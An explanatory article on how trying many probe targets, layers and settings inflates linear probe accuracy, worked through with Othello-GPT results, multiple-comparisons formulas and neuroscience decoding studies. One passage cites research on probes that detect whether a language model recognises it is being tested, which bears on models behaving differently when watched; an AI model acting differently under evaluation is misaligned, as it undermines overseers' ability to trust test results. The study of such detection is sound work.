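# How trying many target definitions inflates linear probe results, and how to correct for it

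## Linear probes and the choice of what to probe for

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from a frozen neural network's activations. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries. If a simple function of the activations predicts the variable correctly on examples outside the probe's training data, then something in the network tracks that variable. The variable's decodability is how well the probe does on those examples.

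Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. The network computes them in stages, called layers, each of which uses the numbers from the layer before, so a probe can be attached at any of eight places in a network with eight layers. Othello-GPT, the network behind most of the results below, produces 512 activations per layer for each move in a game. For a variable with three possible values, a linear probe on one layer has three lists of 512 weights, one for each value. It multiplies the weights in each list by the matching activations, adds up the products, and predicts the value with the highest total. In symbols, the probe is softmax(*Wx*), where *x* holds the 512 activations, *W* holds the weights, and the softmax function turns the three totals into probabilities. Training the probe adjusts only *W*.

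*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's critical review of the method, describes probing with two functions. The network *f* maps an input *x* to an output and produces activations *f<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) at layer *l*; the probe *g* maps those activations to a property *z*. The researcher chooses the layer, the kind of probe, the data and the property. The choice of *z* is the freest, because somebody has to decide how to turn the state of the world into labels before any training can start. A target definition is one way of making those labels.

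### Scoring a probe

A probe with hundreds of weights per class can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so researchers divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to set the weights, the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training or how heavily to penalise large weights (the regularisation strength), and the test data only at the end, to compute the score. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which re-measures several published probing results, split 1,000 games of Othello this way. It used 60% of the games for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and the type of probe, and 20% for the final score, and it kept all positions from a given game in the same part.

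A probe's accuracy means little without the chance level, the accuracy a predictor can reach without looking at the activations. The chance level is 50% for two equally common classes and higher for unequal ones. If the answer is "no" nine times out of ten, a probe that always outputs "no" is 90% accurate.

Suppose a probe for a two-class target, with both classes equally common, is tested on 200 positions, each from a different game, and gets 126 (63%) right. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that the activations carry no information about the target. If that is true, the probe's answers are as good as 200 coin tosses. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true. Two hundred fair coins come up heads 126 times or more about once in 7,000 attempts, so the p-value is about 0.00014, and most people would reject the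 null hypothesis. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes a single probe, fixed before anyone looked at the test data.

### One network, two sets of labels

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8×8 board. Play starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Every move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between two discs of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

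In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal play. Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network that underlies large language models. Its input was a list of moves, each given as the name of a square, with no board, and it was trained only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games do not explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with one particular opening move of the four possible, a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

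Probes are a natural way to test whether the network computes the board on its own. Li and colleagues labelled each of the 64 squares "black", "white" or "empty" after each move and trained probes to predict the labels. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of 20.4% to 23.1% across the eight layers. On a copy of the network with random weights, their error rates were 26.7% to 28.9%, so training the network on 20 million games lowered the error by only five to seven percentage points. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, reduced the error to 1.7% at the seventh layer. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form.

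*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained weights but changed the labels. A disc was "mine" if it had the colour of the player about to move and "yours" if it had the other colour; empty squares stayed "empty". The linear probes were trained on 3.5 million game sequences, though about 100,000 examples were enough. The paper used 512 validation games to decide when to stop training and 1,000 held-out games to score the probes. Accuracy was 90.9% at the lowest layer and 99.6% at the best one.

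Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a network of the same design and put the two targets side by side, with linear probes throughout:

| Layer | Black / white / empty | Mine / yours / empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
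| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

The black/white column is flat, while the mine/yours column rises with each layer up to the sixth, as one would expect if the network works out the board in steps.

The gap has held up in later work. Garg, with far fewer training positions, measured 74.5% for black/white/empty and 98.6% for mine/yours/empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% on 10,000 test games for a mine/yours-style probe at layer 5. After the researchers deleted the probe's directions from the activations, a freshly trained probe reached only 33%. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to networks trained on variants of Othello with altered rules. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a randomly initialised network, which is worse than always answering "empty" and far below the 71% to 73% that Li and colleagues' error rates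 imply for their own untrained network, so it is probably safer to rely on Li and colleagues for that baseline.

### Why mine/yours is a different target

The labels "mine" and "yours" differ from "black" and "white" because they depend on whose turn it is. A disc that stays black for ten moves is labeled "black" ten times in a row, while its other label alternates between "mine" and "yours". Treating "mine" as "black" and "yours" as "white" therefore gives the wrong label for every disc on the board whenever White is to move.

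The two targets carry the same information once you know whose turn it is, but converting one into the other requires multiplication, which a linear probe cannot do. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. Suppose *m* and *t* can each be read from the activations along its own direction. A linear probe for colour computes *am* + *bt* + *d* for some constants *a*, *b* and *d*, and outputs "black" if the result is positive.

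- Black discs occur at (*m*, *t*) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). To get both right, the probe needs *a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0. Adding the two gives *d* > 0.
- White discs occur at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To get both right, it needs *a* − *b* + *d* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *d* < 0. Adding these gives *d* < 0.

No value of *d* satisfies both, so no choice of weights works, however much training data the researcher has. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the textbook example of something a linear classifier cannot learn. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier write-up of the finding, Nanda speculates that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe succeeded by computing this XOR. He also tested the explanation by holding *t* fixed, which should remove the problem if it comes from *t* changing sign. A linear probe for black/white/empty that he trained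 only on moves with Black to play was nearly perfect. The same probe worked fairly well on White's moves once he swapped its "black" and "white" outputs, though it was less accurate at the corners.

Even if colour is out of a linear probe's reach, the black/white probe still scores 75%, mostly because of the "empty" class, which the two targets share. About 47% of all labels are "empty", because the board starts nearly bare and fills by one disc per move. This agrees with the 52.95% error rate that Li and colleagues give for always answering "empty". Emptiness is easy to read linearly, since a square is empty exactly when nobody has played on it. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 47 + 53/2, or 73.5%. The 75% in the table is barely above that, and Garg finds that a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips, reaches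 about 80% without any access to the network.

There is also a good reason for a network to work with "mine" and "yours". Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rule for a legal move refers only to one's own discs and the opponent's. If every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, the legal moves stay the same, so one computation can serve both sides. This was not obvious to the people who chose the first set of labels, and Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning about "*projecting our preconceptions*" onto a network.

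### From one better target to a search for one

By his own account, Nanda did not find the mine/yours labels by running through candidate targets. He was looking at individual neurons and noticed some that fired on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colours on even moves. That suggested the new labels, and the probe came afterwards. Before hearing of the result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had also predicted that the nonlinear probe relied on some linear representation, though Nanda does not credit him with naming which one. The gain, more than 20 points on 1,000 test games, is also far too large to come from luck in choosing among a few targets.

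Nanda and colleagues also tested the result by changing the network's activations. In each of 1,000 partial games, they pushed the activations along the probe's directions to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" or back. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the push and 0.10 with it. A direction that matched the labels by accident would not be expected to change the network's output in this way.

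Most probing studies have neither of these supports. They have a variable that somebody thinks the network might represent, several reasonable ways to define it, and a table of accuracies. The number of possible definitions is effectively unlimited. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) defines a property of a board as any function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible board. Ten boards allow 1,024 such functions, and Othello has vastly more boards. Karvonen and colleagues settle on 128 properties for Othello (one for each square and colour) and 768 for chess piece placement, plus chess strategy concepts that they chose using their knowledge of the game. They acknowledge that their measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can also read well whether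 the latest move flipped the disc on a given square. Belinkov considers the need to choose the property in advance a basic limitation of probing, and thinks probes are mainly useful to someone who already has expectations about which properties matter.

So a researcher whose first probe fails has good precedent for trying another definition, and after that another layer or another regularisation strength. The search includes every combination tried, whether or not it appears in the paper. The earlier probe that got 63% on 200 positions has a p-value of 0.00014 if it was the only one tried. But suppose the researcher had tried 12 target definitions at each of 8 layers with 5 regularisation strengths, and 63% was the best of the 480 scores.

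Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analyses of the time, which identified regions of its brain as predictive of social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story as a warning, because probing and other methods can also produce plausible-looking findings on networks with random weights. In Othello-GPT there was something to find, and the right labels turned a failed probe into a nearly perfect one. We therefore need to know how much apparent success a long search over labels would produce in a network where there is nothing to find.

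## Why the best of many probe scores is too high

In the invented search, the researcher trains all 480 probes on the same games and scores them on the same 200 held-out positions. The best probe scores 63%, while chance is 50% for each of the 12 targets.

No probe was trained on the 200 positions, so each of the 480 scores, taken alone, is a fair estimate of that probe's accuracy. The best score tends to be too high because the researcher uses the same 200 positions to pick the best probe.

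Each score is *S* = *A* + *e*, where *A* is the probe's true accuracy on an unlimited supply of new positions and *e* is the chance error from testing on these particular 200. For a probe chosen in advance, *e* averages zero. For the winning probe, it usually averages more than zero, because a high *A* and a high *e* both help a probe come first, and most winners have some of both. The selection inflation of a search is the winning probe's *e*, which is its score minus its true accuracy.

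The size of the inflation depends on how close the probes' true accuracies are. The mine/yours probe would beat the black/white probe on any reasonable test set, so its score is about as trustworthy as if nobody had tried black/white. But if all 480 probes have a true accuracy of 50%, the winner is just the luckiest, meaning the one whose score most exceeds its true accuracy. The winner's luck can never exceed the largest luck in the search, and luck varies most at 50% accuracy, so for two-class targets the average inflation is never larger than in this no-signal case, which is also the easiest to calculate.

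### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose the researcher calls a probe successful when its p-value is below some threshold α, usually 0.05. If there is no signal, one test has a probability of α of producing a false positive and 1 − α of not producing one. If *m* tests are independent, the probability that none of them produces a false positive is (1 − α) multiplied by itself *m* times. The probability of at least one is therefore

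1 − (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>.

For 12 tests at 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. So a researcher who tries each of the 12 targets once, at one layer and with one regularisation strength, has almost an even chance of finding a "decodable" variable in a network that represents none of them. With 100 tests the probability is 99.4%. With 480 tests a false positive is practically certain, and the average number of false positives is 24.

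Neuroscientists have the same problem, because a brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes called voxels and each voxel gets its own test. Brainder's blog post *Why the maximum statistic?* gives the example of 1,000 voxels tested at 0.05, of which 50 on average will look significant even if no voxel has a real effect. The family is the set of tests that a researcher wants to protect from false positives as a whole, here all the voxels in the image, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in it. Brainder also points out that this is the probability that the best score exceeds the cutoff, because the highest of *m* scores stays below a cutoff only if all of them do.

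The 63% probe had a p-value of about 0.00014, or one in 7,000. Substituting this for α, with *m* = 480, gives 1 − (1 − 0.00014)<sup>480</sup>, or about 7%. So if the 480 scores were independent and there were no signal anywhere, roughly one such search in fifteen would find a probe at least this good.

### How high the best score climbs

A probe that guesses gets each position right with probability 0.5, so its accuracy on 200 positions has a standard deviation σ of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. On average, the best of *m* such probes has an accuracy of 50% plus a multiple of σ that depends on *m*.

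The answer is at most √(2 ln *m*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the proof is short. Let *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>*m*</sub> be the luck of the *m* probes, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let λ be any positive number.

1. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). Hence exp(λ · E[max *e*]) ≤ E[exp(λ · max *e*)], where E means the average over many repetitions.
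2. The number exp(λ · max *e*) is one of the *m* numbers exp(λ*e*<sub>1</sub>), …, exp(λ*e*<sub>*m*</sub>). All of them are positive, so it cannot exceed their sum.
3. For a normal distribution, exp(λ*e*) averages exp(λ²σ²/2). The sum of *m* such terms therefore averages *m* · exp(λ²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max *e*] ≤ (ln *m*)/λ + λσ²/2.
5. This holds for every λ, so one may take the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 ln *m*)/σ. Both terms then equal half of σ√(2 ln *m*), and so E[max *e*] ≤ σ√(2 ln *m*).

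*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) notes that the proof does not require the scores to be independent. Step 2 only adds averages, which is valid whether or not the quantities are related. Accuracies are not exactly normal, but for a guessing probe on a two-class target, the average in step 3 is never larger than the normal value, so the result still holds.

The ceiling of σ√(2 ln *m*) is fairly loose. For independent normal scores, the exact expected maximum in units of σ is E[max] = *m* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*m*−1</sup> d*x*, where φ(*x*) is the normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a score below *x*. The integrand covers the case in which one score lands at *x* and the other *m* − 1 land below it. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) computed this for 500 scores and got 3.04, while √(2 ln *m*) gives 3.53. They advise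 against using √(2 ln *m*) as an estimate unless *m* is "fantastically large". They recommend instead the point on the normal curve with 0.56/*m* of the area above it, which any spreadsheet can compute and which gives 3.06 for 500 scores.

The table shows what independent tests would do if there were no signal.

| Number of tests *m* | At least one false positive at 0.05 | Average best score, in standard deviations | Ceiling √(2 ln *m*) | Average best accuracy on 200 positions |
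|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 2.15 | 55.4% |
| 12 | 46% | 1.63 | 2.23 | 55.8% |
| 30 | 79% | 2.04 | 2.61 | 57.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 | 3.03 | 58.9% |
| 480 | almost 100% | 3.02 | 3.51 | 60.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.24 | 3.72 | 61.5% |

With 480 independent probes and no real signal, the best accuracy would average about 61%, so the researcher's 63% is only two points above what luck alone would produce. The first 12 tests raise the expected best score by almost 6 points, and the next 468 add only about 5 more, so more than half of the inflation is already present after a dozen tests. The values in the last column are for two classes and 200 positions, and they change a lot with both.

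*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) demonstrates the effect for a related kind of search. Researchers often measure how similar two networks are by comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other and reporting the highest similarity. Gröger and colleagues replaced the activations of both networks with random numbers, so that there was no similarity to find, and scored the pairs of layers with centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The highest score was clearly larger for networks of 128 layers, which have 16,384 pairs to compare, than for networks of two layers, which have four.

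An influential claim holds that language and vision models become more alike as they become more capable. Correcting the similarity scores reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correction also removed a separate bias that grows with layer width, so selecting the best of many scores accounts for some unknown part of that drop.

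### What counts as a comparison

The *m* in these formulas is the number of chances to get a high score by luck. Some changes to a target don't add a chance, because the linear fit stays the same.

Renaming the classes does not change a probe's score. If the researcher swaps the names "black" and "white" everywhere, the new probe has the same lists of weights in a different order and gets the same positions right. Rescaling or shifting a numerical target doesn't change the score of a regression without a penalty either. For example, White's lead in discs is Black's lead times −1, so a regression that predicts one predicts the other after a change of sign in its weights and constant, and it explains the same share of variance. This remains true with a ridge penalty, which penalises the squares of the weights, because the penalty and the squared errors are multiplied by the same factor. With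 a lasso penalty, which uses absolute values, rescaling the target has the same effect as changing the regularisation strength.

The lead of the player about to move, however, counts as a new comparison because its sign depends on whose turn it is, as with mine/yours. Merging classes, such as "black" and "white" into "occupied", also counts, as does splitting "empty" squares into legal and illegal moves. Nonlinear recodings count too, such as the size of the lead regardless of who has it, or whether it exceeds five discs. In all these cases the best-fitting weights differ, and one probe may do well on the 200 positions where another does badly.

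Removing the duplicates still leaves many targets. There are 1,024 ways to label ten boards with 0 or 1. Two of them give every board the same label, and the other 1,022 form pairs that differ only in which class is called 1, so 511 distinct targets remain.

Trying several layers, tokens, types of probe, subsets of the data or measures of success inflates the best score in the same way as trying several targets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a search. The researchers wanted a probe for whether a statement is true, and scored candidates by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They scanned the layers of a large language model with one probe design and kept the best five. At each of those five layers, they then tried three types of probe and three ways of combining tokens, which added 45 combinations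 to the scan. For their other models they kept the winning design and searched only over layers. This inflates the score much less, though they still report the best layer.

### The effective number of comparisons

The 480 probes are not independent. Each transformer layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so the activations at layers 5 and 6 have a lot in common, and probes on them tend to get the same positions right. Two probes that differ only in regularisation strength use the same activations and labels, and often end up with nearly the same weights. If one scores high by luck on the 200 positions, the other probably does too, so trying the second adds little to the expected best score.

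The effective number of comparisons is the number of independent tests that would give the same inflation as the correlated tests actually run. It would be 1 if all 480 scores were identical and 480 if they were all unrelated.

Correlation between the scores lowers the expected maximum. As a simplified case, suppose every pair of the 480 scores has the same positive correlation ρ. Each probe's chance error then has two parts, one shared by all the probes and one of its own. The shared part moves every score together and averages zero, so it doesn't change the average best score. The probe's own part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), so the best score's expected distance above chance is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.54, that distance falls from 3.02 standard deviations to about 2.05, almost the same as for 30 independent tests. Without signal, the average best accuracy is then about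 57% instead of 61%.

Correlations are less uniform in a real search, where they are high between neighbouring layers and regularisation strengths and perhaps zero between unrelated targets. An effective number of 30 would mean that the 40 probes for each target were worth two or three independent ones. If they were worth only one, the effective number would be 12 and the average best accuracy about 56%. Most of the inflation therefore comes from the targets, and the layers and regularisation strengths matter much less than their number suggests. They still matter, and Gröger and colleagues expect a larger search to produce more inflation in ordinary practice even when neighbouring layers are correlated.

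An effective number of 30 gives the right average for the best score, but it is too small for calculating the p-value of a score as high as 63%. Correlated scores behave more like independent ones as the cutoff rises, because even fairly similar probes seldom reach an extreme score together. The false-positive formula gives the 63% score a probability of 1 in 240 if the effective number is 30, and 1 in 15 if it is 480. The true probability lies between the two.

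Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured the inflation from choosing the best layer alone. They trained linear probes to predict properties of words, such as the last letter, at 12 layers in each of 16 language models, with 800 examples per task. The best layer's accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher, depending on the task, than when they chose the layer on one part of the data and scored it on another. With 800 examples, 12 independent and equally good layers would give up to 2.9 points of inflation. The measured inflation was likely smaller because the layers are correlated and because some really are better for these tasks, so chance has less effect on which one scores highest. Inflation of about a point matters little for a probe with 90% accuracy, but it could account for all of a small effect.

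### Comparisons that never reach the paper

A reader needs to know *m* to use any of these formulas, but papers often describe only part of the search. Suppose nine of the twelve targets gave poor scores and the researcher left them out. The paper would then describe 3 × 8 × 5 = 120 probes. A reader who puts 120 into the false-positive formula finds that a score of 63% has a probability of under 2%, which passes the usual threshold of 5%. With the correct number, 480, the probability is about 7%, which does not pass. Leaving out a target is harmless only if the decision had nothing to do with its score, for example if the researcher dropped it because the labels were too expensive to produce.

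The researcher can have a multiple-comparisons problem even after running only one test. Say the probe gets 52% on the 200 positions, and the researcher notices that it does better on the 100 positions where Black is to move. There is a decent argument for looking at those separately, so the paper reports only them. With different data, the probe might have done better on White's moves, and the researcher would have found an argument for reporting those instead. The choice between the two analyses therefore depended on the data. If there is no signal, the better half scores 2.8 points above chance on average, and the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.05 is almost 10%.

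The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. They stress that it can happen without dishonesty, or even a second calculation, because the p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Nanda also split Othello moves by player, but his explanation of why the black/white probe failed gave him a reason to do so before he had the result.

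*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compared how often a probe and a language model's own answers located signals inserted into the model's activations. With the signal inserted at layer 6 with strength 4 and the probe at layer 24, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. The researchers say they chose this setting for their main analysis after examining the whole sweep of layers and strengths. The model's answers reached 89.6% at their best setting, so the probe's 45-point lead depends heavily on the choice of setting. Readers can judge this only because the paper reports both the full sweep and the fact that the setting was chosen after it.

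### Reporting every probe or only the best

Large sweeps are normal in probing, and a large *m* alone is no reason to distrust a study. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied small transformers that work through arithmetic problems in hidden steps, as lists of numbers instead of written words. For a problem with *n* inputs they trained a separate linear probe for every combination of:

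- *n* + 9 positions: the *n* inputs, six hidden steps and three marker tokens
- 4 depths in the network
- 2*n* labels: the *n* inputs, *n* − 1 intermediate results and the answer

The total is (*n* + 9) × 4 × 2*n* probes, which is 288 for three inputs and 896 for seven. If none of the 896 had a real signal to detect, about 45 would still pass a test at the 0.05 level.

For two of the labels in the three-input problem, Liang and Pan show the accuracy at every position and depth as a grid. An intermediate result is easy to read across all six hidden steps. The last input is hard to read there but easy to read at the end, with an accuracy of about 85% just before the answer. Each label has 50 possible values, so the chance level is 2%. With about 1,000 test examples, the best of 896 guessing probes would average under 4%, so selection cannot explain accuracies like these. The grid is also useful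 for smaller effects, because each cell is an unbiased estimate of its own probe's accuracy unless it is picked for its high score. A real signal usually shows up in a run of neighbouring cells, while a lucky cell tends to have few neighbours that score as high. If a paper shows the grid but quotes the highest cell as its result, that estimate is biased upward.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trains 480 probes, one for each of 80 layers on each of six training datasets, to distinguish a model being tested from a model in real use. It scores all of them by AUROC on one dataset and keeps the best probe from each training set. Each of the six winners is the best of 80, so its score on the selection dataset is too high. The paper then runs further validation tests on the six, and scores on new data do not have this inflation.

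When a paper reports only the best layer, it helps if the baseline was selected the same way. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports the best layer for several probes that predict which answer DeepSeek-R1 will give to four-option multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.85%, about seven points above the 25% expected from guessing. But a probe trained on random labels reached 28.24% at its own best layer, which cuts the linear probe's lead to less than four points. The comparison is not exact, because the random-label probe was an attention probe, a more flexible type that combines information from many tokens. The attention probe trained on the real labels reached 87.98%, which is too high to be explained by luck in a search over layers.

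## How large the inflation is for few classes and small datasets

When a search has no signal to find, its average inflation is a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of a guessing probe's accuracy. The multiple depends only on the size of the search (2.51 for 100 independent comparisons), while σ depends on the number of classes and test examples. A guess is right with probability *p*, the chance level, so one example contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent examples divides the variance by *n*, which gives

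σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 50 test examples and two equally common classes, σ is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The best of 100 guessing probes should score about 2.51 × 7.1 = 18 points above chance, or 68% accuracy. With 1,000 examples, σ is only 1.6 points, and the best of 100 averages about 54%.

The table gives the average best accuracy for balanced classes, independent comparisons and no signal.

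| Test examples | Comparisons | 2 classes (chance 50%) | 4 classes (chance 25%) | 8 classes (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 60.8% | 34.7% | 20.1% |
| 50 | 100 | 67.6% | 41.1% | 25.4% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 72.5% | 46.1% | 29.6% |
| 200 | 10 | 55.4% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| 200 | 100 | 58.8% | 32.9% | 18.7% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 61.4% | 35.3% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 52.4% | 27.1% | 14.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 54.0% | 28.5% | 15.2% |
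| 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.1% | 29.5% | 16.0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 50.2% | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50.4% | 25.3% | 12.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 50.5% | 25.4% | 12.8% |

These values come from the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of correct guesses. For two classes, the normal curve used earlier agrees with it to within half a percentage point. The normal curve is less accurate when the chance level is low and the test set is small, because the binomial distribution is then lopsided. For 50 examples, eight classes and 1,000 comparisons, the normal curve gives 27.7% instead of 29.6%.

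The size of the test set matters much more than the size of the search. Quadrupling the test set halves the inflation, while going from 10 comparisons to 1,000 only about doubles it. A researcher who makes a search 100 times larger can therefore keep the inflation constant with four to five times as many test examples. Getting the inflation close to zero takes far more test examples. For the 480 probes of the invented search, reducing the average inflation to one point would take about 23,000 instead of 200.

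*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that datasets in some common collections of probing tasks range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. The same search over 100 two-class probes could add nine points to the best score at the small end of that range and less than half a point at the large end.

More classes make the inflation smaller in percentage points but larger relative to chance. For *c* balanced classes, σ is √(*c* − 1)/(*c*√*n*), which is largest at *c* = 2. Dividing by the chance level 1/*c* gives √((*c* − 1)/*n*), which grows with *c*. With 200 examples and 100 comparisons, the inflation is 8.8 points for two classes (18% of the chance level), 7.9 for four (32%) and 6.2 for eight (49%). So an eight-class probe reported as "1.5 times better than chance" on 200 examples may just be the best of 100 probes that perform at chance.

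If all the two-class probes in a search have a true accuracy of 90% instead of 50%, σ and the inflation are 40% smaller.

### Classifiers trained on noise

Neuroscientists ran into this problem years ago because they often train classifiers on brain recordings with fewer than 100 examples. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, tested how well such classifiers do when there is nothing to learn. They generated 100 datasets of normally distributed random numbers and randomly divided each into two or four classes. They then trained three common types of classifier, varying the number of examples from 24 to 500, and scored them by tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

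With fewer than 100 examples, some random datasets gave accuracies of 70% for two classes and 50% for four, and the effect was similar for all three types of classifier. This roughly matches the table, since 100 random datasets amount to 100 comparisons, and the best of 100 averages 67.6% on 50 examples.

Combrisson and Jerbi also tried to reduce the spread by changing the cross-validation. Splitting the data into five parts gave much the same results as ten, and testing on one example at a time made the spread worse. Repeating the procedure 20 times with different random splits hardly helped, presumably because it averages out variation from the splits but not from the choice of sample. The same thing happened with real recordings from four healthy volunteers and four epilepsy patients. These were made just before each event, so the brain activity could not reflect the event that the classifier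 had to predict.

Their paper includes a table of the accuracy a classifier needs for statistical significance. This is part of it:

| Test examples | 2 classes, p < 0.05 | 2 classes, p < 0.001 | 4 classes, p < 0.05 | 4 classes, p < 0.001 | 8 classes, p < 0.05 | 8 classes, p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 85.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 22.5% | 30.0% |
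| 100 | 58.0% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 39.0% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 61.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 31.2% | 15.0% | 17.2% |

A classifier has to exceed these values, and merely reaching them is not enough. The caption calls them minimal rates, which is easy to misread. For 20 examples and two classes, the 5% threshold is 70%, or 14 correct answers. But the probability of 14 or more correct guesses out of 20 is 0.058, so a significant result takes 15. The reason is that Combrisson and Jerbi used a function that returns the smallest number *z* for which the probability of *more than* *z* correct guesses is at most 5%. The invented 63% probe falls into the same trap. For 200 examples and two classes, the full table has 63.0% as the threshold for p < 0.0001, yet the p-value of 63% is 0.00014. (Their text also gives 70% as the threshold for 40 examples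 at p < 0.001. The 75% in the table is the correct figure.)

The thresholds assume a single classifier chosen in advance. With 200 examples and two classes, the best of 10 probes that guess at random averages 55.4% accuracy, just under the 5% significance threshold of 56%. The best of 100 averages well over it.

They also assume that the answers behave like independent coin tosses, which is optimistic for cross-validation, where the training sets overlap. For 100 examples and a true accuracy of 75%, this assumption implies that 90% of scores fall within about 7 points of the truth. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, reports errors of at least 10 points either way on real brain-imaging data. Across 642 published studies with a median sample of 89, he also found that small studies generally reported higher accuracies than large ones. He suspects this is partly because of noisy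 scores combined with a preference for publishing good ones, though larger studies also tend to have more varied data.

Varoquaux also ran a small search himself, using brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every other session, so that no classifier should do better than 50%, and tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, image smoothing and voxel selection. Scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best score reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. The combinations were all variations on the same analysis, so the effective number of comparisons was probably far below 50, and the increase comes mostly from the shrinking sample.

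### Reusing a test set

So far, the researcher has fixed the list of probes before seeing any test scores, as they could have done with the grid of 480 probes. In practice, people often score one definition, look at the mistakes, and use them to design the next. Suppose the target is whether Black leads by more than five discs, and the researcher changes five to six because the probe then gets more of the 200 test positions right. This choice is called adaptive because the new target depends on the test data.

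*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) compares the two situations. For *k* classifiers fixed in advance, the largest error in a test score is of order √(log *k*/*n*), which grows with *k* as the previous section's ceiling of σ√(2 ln *m*) grows with *m*. For *k* adaptively chosen two-class classifiers, the largest error can be of order √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 classifiers to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.4 and the second by 10.

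It is surprisingly easy to get the faster growth. Take 1,000 test examples with two classes, and write 100 lists of random answers.

1. Submit each list and note its accuracy. About half the lists will score above 50% by luck.
2. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%. Each list is now slightly better than chance on these 1,000 examples, by 1.3 points on average.
3. For each example, give the answer that most of the lists give.

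Because the small advantages add up, the combined list gets about 60% of the test examples right, compared with 54% for the best single list. It contains no knowledge, so the same method would get 50% on new examples. Feldman and colleagues attribute a majority-vote attack of this kind to earlier work by Blum and Hardt, and improve on it by giving the more accurate lists more weight.

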